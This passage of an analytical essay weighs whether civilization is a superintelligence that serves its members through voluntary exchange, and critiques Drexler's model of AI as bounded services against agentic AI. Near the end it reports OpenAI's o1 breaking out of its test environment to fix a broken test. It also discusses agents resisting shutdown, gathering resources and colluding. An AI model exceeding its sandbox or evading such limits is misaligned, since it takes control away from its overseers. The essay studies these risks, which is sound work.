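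Henrich used the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its few thousand inhabitants apparently stopped making several things their ancestors had made, including bone tools. Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich extended the idea in 2016 in *Innovation in the collective brain*, where they argued that most inventions come from luck, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. In their account, the rate of innovation depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they learn from each other and how much they differ.

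The archaeological evidence is disputed. Also in 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the models depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as everyone having access to the best teacher, and that the record does not show population size driving changes in technology. The claim that a modern engineer relies on far more past work than one person could redo is more secure than the claim about Tasmania, because it doesn't depend on whether larger islands had better fishhooks.

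Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers on a Google team, argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that past leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate without each person having to rediscover it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then made institutions that could plan over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, and the researchers conclude that the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

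Evans and colleagues see today's AI as a continuation of this sequence, since language models are trained on the written record of human social life, and some seem to reason by generating an internal debate. They therefore expect the next leap in intelligence to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents in shifting combinations, which they call centaurs. They expect this intelligence to grow the way a city does. They also think that most worry about a single godlike mind leads to policies against something that may never exist.

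Evans and colleagues advise putting as much effort into institutions for AI agents as into the agents themselves. The usual way of training an AI, in which people rate its answers, resembles a parent correcting a child and will not scale to billions of agents. Courtrooms are an alternative model, because they depend more on well-defined roles such as judge, attorney and jury than on who fills them. Evans and colleagues would give AI agents similar roles and have some agents check others. For example, a labor department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for unfair effects on some groups.

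The history supports them only in part. They cite the "social brain" hypothesis, which links primate intelligence to the size of social groups, but the hypothesis is about brain size, so it implies that individual brains and societies grew together. Chimpanzees also live in groups, but no group of them has developed accounting. Good organization seems to multiply what its members can do, which is a reason to organize AI agents well. It does not follow that more capable members are unimportant, or that a single very capable system is impossible.

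Evans and colleagues also doubt that "human scale" means anything, because human intelligence is already collective. This is a good objection to comparing a machine with one unaided person, who would not have language or arithmetic without other people. It is a weaker objection to DeepMind's test, which compares the machine with large groups of experts who have textbooks and computers.

### Acting as one

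A group could be very capable and still not be an agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group is an agent if it forms views about the world, has goals, and acts on both with reasonable consistency. Consistency is harder for a group than it looks. Suppose three directors agree that their company should build a factory only if demand will be high and costs will stay low.

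| | Will demand be high? | Will costs stay low? | Build the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority still votes against the factory. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining opinions can always avoid such contradictions while accepting every set of consistent individual views and treating all members and all questions alike. A board can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two conditions, demand and costs, and letting the decision follow from them. It will then build a factory that two of its three directors oppose. List and Pettit see this as a sense in which a group can have a mind of its own, because its views do not simply follow from what most members think on each question.

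A corporation with procedures of this kind can be an agent, though a loosely unified one. W. Daniel Hillis, a computer scientist, thinks that corporations and states are already powerful artificial intelligences with goals of their own. *I Think, Therefore AI* (Hillis 2015) argues that people designed organizations to serve them but did so imperfectly, so the organizations' goals drifted. *Emergences* (Hillis 2019) argues that neither the founders nor the shareholders, employees or customers of a modern corporation fully control it. Hillis appeals to Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems, which holds that a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. Software has also made companies more unified, since the computer may not allow a clerk to make a kind exception.

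Hillis describes corporations as much more powerful than people in some respects, such as following every detail of a bill through a legislature, and much weaker in others. An older LessWrong post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, makes a similar case by pointing out that economists routinely treat organizations as having preferences. It also reports an objection from the AI researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who thought that organizations are less versatile than people. He had a point about individual firms. A steel company has no use for a theorem about prime numbers, and its managers would not know whom to hire to prove one.

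Arbital stresses that people in a corporation do not always put its interests first. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of going to prison, and staff will not do just anything to keep the company in business. A corporation also thinks no faster than the people in it and can do little to improve their brains. Arbital's hypothetical machine, whose only goal is to make paperclips, might rewrite its own methods of thinking, run much faster than people and make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. These differences would be large even if the machine and the corporation began with equal ability.

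Markets and civilizations are further from being agents than corporations are. Traders keep prices consistent because they can profit from any mismatch, but no one acts on the whole set of prices on the market's behalf. Today's civilization consists of states that fight each other, and it has nothing like a board of directors to settle what it believes as a whole.

Some writers who seem to support the claim about civilization don't fully accept it, for this reason. The statistician Cosma Shalizi suggested in 2012 that the Singularity, the moment when runaway intelligence transforms the world, had already happened in the industrial revolution, with the rise of markets and bureaucracies. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, develops the comparison and adds democracy and large language models to the list. But he denies that any of these is intelligent or can make choices. He sees them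 as ways of condensing more knowledge than anyone could hold, which lose detail in the process, as a price leaves out the reasons for a shortage. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, make the same comparison between large models and markets. They reject the word "intelligence", but their view supports the claim that civilization's output is superhuman.

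The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that the resemblance between capitalism and a superintelligent AI does not make dangerous AI any less likely. His *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) responds to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had argued that fears of a superintelligent AI are really fears of capitalism, which also pursues its goal without regard for anything else. Alexander accepts that both are non-human processes that push toward a goal, but replies that the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants does not prove that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant. Some of his readers objected that Chiang's real subject was capitalism, not AI. Alexander's point still holds, and it applies equally to people who admire civilization, since a machine could be a superintelligence even if civilization is already one.

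### The sense the argument needs

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson's argument requires civilization to sustain, over a long time, output that is both broad and far beyond what any person or firm could produce. Miller and Drexler's test, which counts the problems a system can solve for an outsider, measures roughly this. Civilization passes it easily, which is a good reason not to replace it with something untested. The argument doesn't require civilization to play better chess than Carlsen or to be an agent. In their account civilization has no single set of goals, and a civilization that acted with a single will would look a lot like the singleton they want to avoid.

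The fourth premise, that no single system can match civilization, needs more support because it compares civilization with a machine rather than a person. Civilization outperforms individuals by dividing work among many people and keeping what earlier generations learned. A machine trained on most of what those generations wrote, and able to run as many copies of itself as there are people, might have both advantages. It might also be better at problems that can't be divided, where civilization can do no better than its most capable people.

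## Whether voluntary exchange makes civilization serve its members

Civilization could be intelligent without being good for its members, so the argument needs the third premise to show that it is good for them. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson base this premise on people's freedom to refuse deals that would hurt them.

### Alice, Bob and the upper right corner

Foresight Institute's chapter on voluntary cooperation explains this with a diagram. A dot in the middle stands for the world as it is, and every other point is a world that Alice and Bob could move to. Alice prefers points that are higher up and Bob prefers points further to the right, so the upper right quarter holds the worlds that both prefer to the present one. Voluntary cooperation can take them there, since neither has a reason to resist.

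A diagonal line through the dot separates changes that raise Alice and Bob's total welfare from changes that lower it. The authors instead test whether a change falls in the upper right quarter. A change that raises Alice's welfare by 6 and lowers Bob's by 1 fails this test, even though it raises the total. One that raises Alice's by 2 and Bob's by 3 passes.

A diagram of the whole civilization would need billions of axes, one for each person, but most deals involve only a few of them. Alice can trade with Bob while Carol trades with Dave, without either pair knowing of the other. If each deal helps two people and doesn't affect anyone else, many deals together make nearly everybody better off. Paretotropism is supposed to work this way, and it depends on the authors' assumption that most people's activities have no strong connection to most other activities.

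Voluntary exchange can also stall. Suppose Alice has a cow and wants grain, Carol has grain and wants fruit, and Bob has fruit and wants a cow. No two of them can make a swap that suits both, though a three-way exchange would suit everyone. Money solves this because each can sell to one person and buy from another. Other cases are harder. Trams might make a city built around cars better for all its residents, but a tram line loses money until people live near it, and few people will move near a line that doesn't exist. The authors accept that there may be no route on which everyone gains at every step, and they hope for better tools of cooperation.

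People also refuse some deals that would leave them better off. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split ten tokens, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A nine-to-one split would leave both better off than nothing, but people often reject it as unfair. A reader pointed out on LessWrong that someone who always accepts one token may never get a better offer. Duettmann agreed, and replied that voluntary cooperation should be the overall strategy whether or not it leads to outcomes that everyone prefers, though it often does. That is reasonable, but the third premise depends on the good outcomes, since they are the reason for calling civilization aligned.

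### A civilization without a utility function

The three authors argue that civilization's intelligence and safety both depend on its having no utility function. Civilization can still have a direction, because if every step makes someone better off and nobody worse off, any total that gives each person's welfare a positive weight goes up at every step. But there is no rule for choosing between two worlds that different members prefer. Suppose Alice and Bob each start with 5. They might bargain their way to 8 for Alice and 6 for Bob, or to 6 for Alice and 8 for Bob, depending on who made which offer first. Once they reach either world, they will not agree to move to the other, because one of them would lose.

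The safety argument is mainly about mistakes in specifying a machine's goal. A machine that maximizes a single goal will sacrifice anything the goal leaves out for slightly more of what it includes. If its designers forgot that people like quiet, it might fill every street with noise to raise output by 1 percent. In a civilization based on voluntary exchange, people who like quiet can refuse to sell it, and nobody has to list quiet as a goal in advance. This is a real advantage, and the argument resembles Hayek's point about local knowledge.

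However, voluntary exchange works only for things that someone has a right to withhold. Civilization's lack of a goal doesn't make it safe, either. An arms race also has no goal, but it can ruin two states that each respond sensibly to the other's weapons, even though neither wanted that outcome.

### Voluntary compared with what?

Suppose Bob has 10 and Alice has nothing. Alice threatens to burn down Bob's barn unless he pays her. Losing the barn would leave him with 2, so he pays her 5.

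| | Bob has | Alice has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice leaves Bob alone | 10 | 0 |
| Alice burns the barn | 2 | 0 |
| Bob pays | 5 | 5 |

The payment is a Pareto improvement over the burnt barn, because Bob gains 3 and Alice gains 5, but it leaves Bob with half of what he had when he was left alone. So whether the payment falls in the upper right quarter depends on which of these two starting points the dot marks.

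Duettmann, Miller and Peterson's definitions do not rule out this payment, although they would call it involuntary and much of their book is about preventing such threats. They propose to rely on "revealed preferences", meaning what people's choices show about what they want. By paying, Bob reveals that he prefers 5 to 2. His choice doesn't show how he ranks 10, because Alice no longer lets him choose it. For non-human players, they describe a voluntary interaction as one in which each side responds according to its "internal logic". Bob's payment fits that description too, because he is following his own internal logic when he pays.

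In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a baseline for telling threats from offers. A threat makes someone worse off than in the normal and morally expected course of events, and an offer makes them better off. But what is normal and what is morally expected can differ. In Nozick's example, an owner who beats a slave every morning proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick thought the baseline should be the one the slave would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat.

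In a 1987 book also called *Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer tied the baseline more closely to rights. In his account, a proposal is coercive only if refusing it would leave people worse off than they have a right to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. A creditor who says "pay or I'll sue" is therefore not coercing the debtor, although the debtor will suffer for refusing. Nor does a surgeon coerce a patient who will die without an amputation.

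This creates a difficulty for the third premise. People cannot settle their rights through voluntary exchange alone, because they need to know those rights before they can tell which exchanges are voluntary. Alice and Bob must already agree that the barn is Bob's, and they may not agree if Bob's grandfather drove Alice's grandfather off the land. The dot in the diagram represents the world as it is, including the results of past conquests, and all later bargains start from there.

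A defender can reply that reopening every old claim by force would set off the conflicts the authors most want to avoid. People with very different ideas of justice may still accept present possession as a starting point. The authors describe their aim as "depessimizing, not optimizing", meaning that avoiding disaster matters more than reaching the best world. This is a good argument for keeping the peace, but it gives much less assurance to people who start with nothing.

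### Harm to outsiders

Harm from a trade may be too small for anyone to notice when it is spread over billions of people, unlike the damage a factory does to one neighbor's property. Suppose a trade gains its two parties $10 between them and costs every person on Earth one five-hundred-millionth of a dollar. With 8 billion people, the total cost is $16. If people make a billion such trades a day, the average person gains $1.25 a day from trading and loses $2 to the side effects. Every trade is voluntary and has almost no effect on any particular outsider, but people are on average 75 cents a day worse off than if nobody had traded. Greenhouse gas emissions can work this way.

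Requiring consent from everyone affected would prevent these losses, but it would also stop nearly everything else, because anyone affected could hold out for a payment. Most people also want to allow some kinds of harm to outsiders. Suppose a bakery opens across the street from an older one and takes half its customers. The old baker is worse off and never agreed to it, so the opening is not a Pareto improvement, even if the town now has better bread. People who want to allow the new bakery but forbid it to fill the street with smoke have to decide that the old baker has a right to clean air but not to his customers. This seems sensible, but it is another judgment about rights that exchange does not supply.

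People can also feel forced to join in because everyone else has. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American college students what it would take for them to leave social media for four weeks. If other students stayed, they wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid an average of $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Their individual choices suggested that they valued the apps, even though many would have preferred a world without them.

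### Weak bargainers and poor judges

A deal can benefit both sides and still leave one of them with very little. Suppose a worker's labor is worth 100 a week to the only employer in a valley, and the worker could otherwise live on 50 by grazing animals on common land. Any wage between 50 and 100 is better for both than no deal. If someone fences off the common and the worker's alternative falls to 20, the employer can cut the wage to 21 and the worker will accept it. That contract is a Pareto improvement over no deal, but the worker is much worse off than before the common was fenced.

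Colonial governments used this method on purpose. In much of British-ruled Africa they demanded a cash tax on every hut, partly to make farmers who had fed themselves work for wages in mines and on settlers' land. In 1923 the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued that ordinary property law also coerces people. The law lets owners keep others away from food and land, so people without property must accept an owner's terms to eat. Wertheimer would call many such bargains exploitation rather than coercion, because someone can gain from a deal, agree to it freely and still get an unfairly small share.

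A civilization in which one party takes 99 percent of every gain would still be paretotropic. This matters for human wages in an economy with superhuman AI, because people with no other way to support themselves might accept very little.

The third premise also assumes that people know what is good for them. A gambler may willingly put a week's wages into a slot machine on Friday and regret it on Sunday. A Pareto improvement has to be better by each party's own standards, but the gambler's standards differ between the two days. Exchange lets people correct some mistakes, since those who dislike a restaurant can eat somewhere else next time. This works well for cheap things that people buy often, and much less well for pensions or addictive drugs.

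Sellers can also learn to profit from buyers' mistakes. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the book's AI chapter applied this to superintelligent AI, arguing that people make systematic mistakes and so may accept trades that aren't good for them. Reliably identifying the good trades would require solving much of the problem of giving an AI the right values, and relying on consent was supposed to avoid that problem.

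The objection is strong when one side is far better at persuasion than the other. What adults of roughly equal ability agree to is usually better evidence of their interests than a stranger's guess. Children are an exception. In a footnote, the three authors mention Taking Children Seriously, a parenting philosophy based on finding solutions that parent and child both prefer. Few parents would try this when a toddler is in immediate danger.

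### The orangutan objection

The same commenter argues that voluntary dealing has been good for humans but not for orangutans, which are bad at taking part in human society. Orangutans can do things that humans can't, but they still have no place in the economy. The commenter expects humans to be in the same position once there are superintelligent AIs, which would take from humans in every way the rules allowed. This could happen even if the AIs were open and cooperative.

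Orangutans can lose their homes without anyone breaking a contract. A company buys forest in Borneo, clears it, plants oil palms and sells the oil to willing customers. In 2018 Maria Voigt and colleagues estimated that the island had lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015, through hunting and other killing as well as forest loss. The orangutans were there before the company, but they have no property rights, so the sale of their forest counts as voluntary. People who are not yet born similarly cannot refuse a deal that uses up a fishery.

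Duettmann, Miller and Peterson blame the mistreatment of animals on the lack of a voluntary framework between species. They argue that humans have a chance other animals never had, because they are creating the new intelligences and can set boundaries in advance. They also suggest that AIs might value humans for being different, just as people find their lives richer because animals are not human.

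The second reply is weak, because many people are fond of orangutans and still buy palm oil. The point about boundaries is better, but it means that humans would need enforceable rights because voluntary exchange alone would not protect them. The institutions meant to prevent coercion would have to uphold those rights even when humans had little to sell and little power to defend themselves, which would be difficult.

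### Whether civilization has become more voluntary

Foresight Institute's chapter on AI claims that civilization "increasingly favors voluntary cooperation", which is partly a claim about history. Its main evidence is a decline in violence. It cites the researcher Max Roser's data on prehistoric and stateless societies, where violence caused between less than 5 percent and about 60 percent of deaths. In 2007, international violence caused 0.04 percent of deaths worldwide. The comparison is uneven because the modern figure leaves out murder, which accounts for somewhat under 1 percent of deaths today. With murder included, the decline is smaller but still large when measured against most of the earlier societies.

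The authors also cite the "Long Peace" since the Second World War, and note that the statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb think it may only be a gap between major wars. If such wars start at random about once a century, the chance of going 80 years without one is e^(−0.8), or about 45 percent, so the long gap is weak evidence that the danger has fallen. Duettmann's 2025 revision adds that the decline in violence has been imperfect "especially more recently". The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded more deaths from organized violence in 2022 than in any year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. In 2024 it counted 61 conflicts involving a state, the most since its records began in 1946.

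Deaths are also a poor measure of coercion. When Bob pays Alice because she threatened him, nobody gets hurt and no statistic records the threat. A dictatorship may have few killings because everyone knows what would happen if they disobeyed.

The Atlantic slave trade shows that a huge network of exchange can grow around coercion. Ships carried about 12.5 million people from Africa, of whom about 10.7 million survived the voyage. Merchants, insurers and planters dealt with each other by contract. Prices worked as they do in Hayek's example of tin. When demand from English mills raised the price of cotton, planters in Mississippi bought more land and more enslaved people. The price did not reflect the burden of the work on the people who did it, because they could not refuse.

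Even so, the long-term trend supports the argument. Adam Hochschild, in *Bury the Chains* (2005), estimates that well over three quarters of the world's people lived in some form of bondage, including serfdom, at the end of the eighteenth century. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labor in 2021, or about one person in 290. The definitions differ, but that could hardly explain such a large change. People have also become much richer. According to Foresight Institute's chapter, nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day around 1820, and only about one in ten did in 2015.

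It is less clear that voluntary exchange caused the decline of bondage. The argument relies on a feedback in which people gain more from cooperation than from violence, so they come to depend on cooperation and defend its rules. But Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, in *Time on the Cross* (1974), found that slavery was profitable in the American South right up to the Civil War. Historians disputed much of the book but largely accepted this finding. A revolt ended slavery in Haiti, a war ended it in the United States, and an act of Parliament ended it in most of the British Empire.

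If people have a right to own themselves, abolition only returned what slaveholders had taken. If the baseline is instead the law at the time, abolition was not a Pareto improvement, because slaveholders lost property. The British Parliament used the legal baseline in its 1833 act, which gave slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending. The people they had enslaved got no compensation, and most had to keep working for the same owners, largely unpaid, until 1838.

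## Superintelligence as a collection of services

Consent matters in a human economy because people have interests that a bad deal can harm. A superintelligence could be loosely organized like an economy even if most of its parts had no interests. Drexler (2019) described such a system in *Reframing Superintelligence* and called it comprehensive AI services, in which many task-focused systems share the work and some develop new systems. He argued against the common picture of a superintelligence as one artificial mind that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to pursue them better.

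A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client within limits on time and resources. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, returns a translation, and is then finished. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but developers who optimize it for good, cheap translations will focus that knowledge on the text. Drexler argues that stronger optimization for a bounded task makes a system's behavior narrower, because effort on anything else is wasted. A translator that used computing time to plan world domination would lose clients to one that only translated.

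### From automated research to general ability

Drexler assumes that progress in AI will let machines take over human tasks one by one, including the parts of AI research that people still do. On this assumption, AI will speed up its own development. By 2017 researchers already had programs that searched for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define the search space.

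In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines until they far exceed human intelligence. Later writers usually imagined one AI improving itself. In Drexler's version, the stock of technology improves, while each program can stay as its developers released it. For example, one program finds a better training algorithm, engineers use it to train a program that designs chips, and the new chips allow a larger search for training algorithms.

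Treating superintelligence as a collection of services depends on separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns fast, and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. Software developers routinely separate learning from competence when they train a system, freeze it and release it. A fleet of self-driving cars can send data from millions of miles of driving a day to a central development system, which produces an upgrade for all of them, so no car has to modify itself while driving.

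A fixed set of services would not be fully general, because someone could always ask for a task that none of them covers. Drexler therefore includes the service of developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants software that can detect a newly discovered disease in scans. One service clarifies the request with the doctors, others propose designs and train a system, and others look for its mistakes before and after release. The collection can then do something new, although no single service can do everything. Development services are built by other development services, just as toolmakers use tools that other toolmakers made, and Drexler calls this regress "loopy, not infinite".

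In this model, agents are products that clients may order, and progress does not depend on them. Drexler expected people to want systems that plan and act, but argued that a self-modifying general agent would add little value, because anyone able to build one could more easily use the same technology to provide services. He thought somebody would probably still build one unless others actively prevented it, and that good AI services would make building one easier. He hoped that superhuman security services would by then be able to contain such an agent.

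### Why many agents need not act as one

Writers on AI safety often assumed that a group of superintelligent agents would behave like one big agent, partly because of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if an agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways, it acts as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the option with the highest expected utility. One of these conditions is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

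Drexler points out that these conditions are easy to satisfy. An agent that never does anything satisfies them, and so does an agent that acts only once, because it makes no second choice that could contradict the first. A superhuman translator can be perfectly rational in this sense even if its utility depends only on the page it is translating.

A group of rational agents may also lack a utility function of its own. Suppose two services, A and B, share a network, and each can send data at a moderate rate or at full rate. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

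| | B sends at a moderate rate | B sends at full rate |
|---|---|---|
| A sends at a moderate rate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A sends at full rate | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each gain by sending at full rate, whatever the other does, so both do and each gets 1. The pair therefore does not behave like a single agent that runs both services and values both payoffs, which would have chosen the moderate rate and got 3 for each.

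The conflict is a nuisance here, but Drexler wants developers to use such conflicts. One system could propose a design for a bridge while another is scored on finding flaws in it. A client can ask the second system about the first, which would be pointless if both were parts of one agent with one goal.

The argument shows that a collection of agents can fail to be an agent, not that it usually will. A company can become something like an agent if it has the right procedures, as List and Pettit argued. An owner could also train all its services together to raise its profits, and the better this training worked, the more the services would act like a single agent. Drexler accepted that combinations of services might start to behave like agents without anyone intending it, though he thought developers could easily prevent collusion.

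### An economy that may have one owner

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) traces Drexler's model to the software markets that Drexler and Miller designed in 1988, where programs had their own resources and property rights. Both designs rely on specialization, and both let components work together without information about how the others function. A client needs to know only what a service does, much as a manufacturer that uses tin needs to know only its price.

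But comprehensive AI services do not need prices, property or consent. One company could own every service and assign the work by command. Drexler states that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralization, and that faster progress could lead to strong centralization.

Pooled learning also favors centralization. A self-driving car that meets a badly marked junction can report it to a central system, which can then use that knowledge in every other car. Hayek thought that this kind of knowledge could not reach a planner, so the man on the spot had to make the decisions. Some local knowledge is harder to collect. The car's cameras do not record how much the passenger would pay to arrive ten minutes earlier.

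Drexler's model thus supports the idea that a system can be superintelligent without containing a superintelligent individual, but not the premise that civilization serves its members because they can refuse bad deals. A dictator who owned a complete set of services would have a superintelligence and would need far fewer people's cooperation than dictators do now. Drexler makes a similar point in his preface, where he describes the problem of what AI systems might choose to do as relatively tractable and suggests that his analysis shifts attention to what humans might choose to do with them.

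### How much one service has to do

Hanson thinks that Drexler and his critics disagree mainly about "lumpiness", meaning how many tasks a system must combine to be efficient. If it must combine enough of them, the system is a general agent. He compares the critics to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end with a few giant firms running everything. Economists have since studied when a firm should make something itself rather than buy it. Making it tends to be better if it has to fit closely with the firm's main decisions, or if a useful contract for it is hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge.

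Hanson suspects that people who expect one unified AI are repeating Marx's mistake. He argues that anyone who worries about very large AI firms should first remove the policies that already favor size, such as rules that are expensive to comply with even for small firms, and taxes on trade between firms but not within them.

His analogy is better evidence about firms than about AI models, which have different costs. The AI researcher Richard Ngo notes in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If AI services also need similar faculties, building these once may be cheaper. Suppose 100 services each need $50 million of training in language and $1 million of training for their special task. Building them separately costs $5.1 billion. If they share one language model, the total is $150 million.

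Ngo also doubts that complex tasks divide neatly. To write about Drexler's report, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of it, which kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how a service for understanding ideas could pass that impression on to a service for writing essays. Ngo would accept an AI made of modules, but he objects to requiring that people specify each module's job, or even understand it, because systems that learn their own internal structure tend to do better.

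This leads Ngo to a dilemma. Powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Some system also has to combine the services, and it would need broad knowledge, superhuman planning and enough time to carry out long projects. That makes it look a lot like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo guesses that Drexler would split this overseer into smaller services as well. They would then disagree about whether a divided overseer could compete with a unified one.

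Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, wrote the summary that introduced many readers to Drexler's model. He agreed that services would come first, but expected a single system to overtake them through end-to-end training, in which developers adjust the whole system at once to improve the final result. A translation program, for example, might have one part that analyzes the grammar and another that chooses the words. If the first part discards the clue that a sentence is a joke, the second cannot recover it. End-to-end training can teach the system to keep the clue. By 2019 this approach had already outperformed hand-built structures in image recognition and language.

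Drexler replied to Shah that a broad set of abilities contains many separate paths from input to result, so nobody can train all of it end to end. He also thought that skills such as organic chemistry and ancient Greek do little to improve each other. Shah later forecast in more detail that, on each task, a unified system would outperform a structured combination of services once it had enough data, computing power and model size, and that harder tasks would require more of these. People would therefore use structured combinations for the hardest tasks at any given time, while unified systems took over the tasks that combinations had handled before. This forecast fits later events better than the idea that one design would replace the other.

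### Why tools become agents

"Tool AI" is a simpler idea related to Drexler's model. A tool AI gives people information and leaves all action to them, as a map program does when it suggests a route. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act will outcompete such tools.

One of his arguments is that the economic reward for removing people from a process grows as machines improve. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, even infinitely fast machines can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person's approval can become at most twice as fast, and one that spends a tenth of its time waiting can become at most ten times as fast. As the machines improve, people account for a larger share of the remaining time, so removing them speeds up the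 process more.

People may also stop contributing anything useful. In chess matches between teams of humans and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Gwern reports that by about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. Suppose a cable has a break in one of its 1,000 one-meter sections, and a test at any joint shows which side the break is on. A program that chooses each test after seeing the last result can halve the search every time, so it needs at most 10 tests. Someone who has to choose all the tests in advance must test all 999 joints to be sure of finding the break. An agent can also decline to act, so he concludes that it can always match a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting helps.

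This second argument does little to weaken Drexler's case, because his services are allowed to act. The cable program chooses its own tests and still stops when it has found the break, and goals beyond that job would not help it.

The economic argument is more of a threat to Drexler's position, since he wants people to keep the important decisions. He answers that speed matters most in tactical decisions, such as how to steer a missile. In strategic decisions, he argues, quality matters more, people have time to compare the plans that AI systems suggest, and leaders will not want to give up their authority. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and its owners may tell the system to maximize shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

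In the discussion of Shah's summary, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked why someone could not connect a planning service to a service that carries out plans, and connect both to the internet. Shah answered that this would at least allow safety checks that a unified agent would not, such as reading the plan before it was carried out. Dai had already raised the possibility that someone in a hurry would skip that step.

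Dai also questioned Drexler's hope that superhuman security services would be ready before the first dangerous agent. This hope is probably the weakest point in Drexler's case for safety. It requires a period when services are good enough to build strong defenses but not yet easy to turn into an agent, and Drexler gave little reason to expect one.

Developers have followed the incentives Gwern described. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. It recalls that OpenAI's model o1, while working on a limited task, broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Limiting a system's task therefore does not by itself limit the means the system uses.

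### What developers built

OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section and concluded that his general model fitted the new systems quite well, although the technology was unlike anything he had expected. He had imagined specialized systems for different services, but one language model could provide many. He conceded that this considerably weakened his argument that general agents would be more complicated to build. He also found it "far from reassuring" that language models, which he thought had no goals of their own, could readily play the part of an agent with terrible goals.

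| What Drexler expected in 2019 | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research one task at a time | Correct. Developers use models to write code, select and create training data, and grade other models' answers |
| Developers train a system and then release it in fixed form | Mostly correct, though many systems now keep notes from one session to the next |
| Specialized systems provide most services | Mostly wrong. A few general models provide a great many, often after extra training or instructions for the task |
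| General agents offer little extra value | Wrong as a forecast of demand. The leading companies compete to build and sell them |
| Broad ability comes from coordinating many components | Partly correct. Demanding projects often use many components, but these may be copies of one general model |

Drexler did see an advantage in general models, because developers can easily adapt them to narrow roles. In the example of the 100 services, each service is a thin layer on top of the same $50 million language model. Ngo was right about the shared faculties, and Drexler was right that clients would still mostly buy help with particular tasks. But the thin layers give less protection than separate systems would. A general model that a company has set up as a translator may still be able to help someone break into a computer, which a translation program that knows only languages cannot do.

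In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler sums up his view by calling intelligence a resource rather than an entity. People would apply it to tasks as they apply electricity, and the main question would be what to do with it, not what "the AI" will do to them. Animals evolved a drive to survive because those without it left no descendants, but developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks. Drexler therefore sees no reason why self-preservation must underlie the models' behavior. He accepts that a system with persistent, unlimited goals would tend to gather resources and resist being shut down, but he denies that high ability requires such goals.

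He would organize powerful AI the way institutions organize large projects. Several models would generate competing plans and critiques of each other's plans. People would choose among the plans with AI advice, specialized systems would carry out the parts within fixed budgets, and other systems would monitor the results. People reached the Moon through organizations of this kind, even though nobody understood the whole project.

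Drexler thinks that AI development has moved in his direction, because systems with several components have become dominant. He cites a 2024 observation by AI researchers at Berkeley that the best results increasingly came from such systems. This is good evidence that structure is useful, but weaker evidence that intelligence will remain a resource. "Resource" describes a frozen model that answers a question and stops better than it describes an agent that works on a project for days, chooses its own intermediate steps and has access to a company's files. Drexler's argument shows that developers could get superintelligent work without building agents of that kind. Whether they build them anyway depends on customer demand and competition.

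### A patchwork of lesser agents

Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply a similar idea to human-level general intelligence, the ability to perform any task that people routinely perform. They suggest that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, each of which falls short of it alone. These agents might work together in fully automated firms or trade in their own markets. Tomašev and colleagues draw partly on Drexler's model but put more weight on agents, which he treated as optional.

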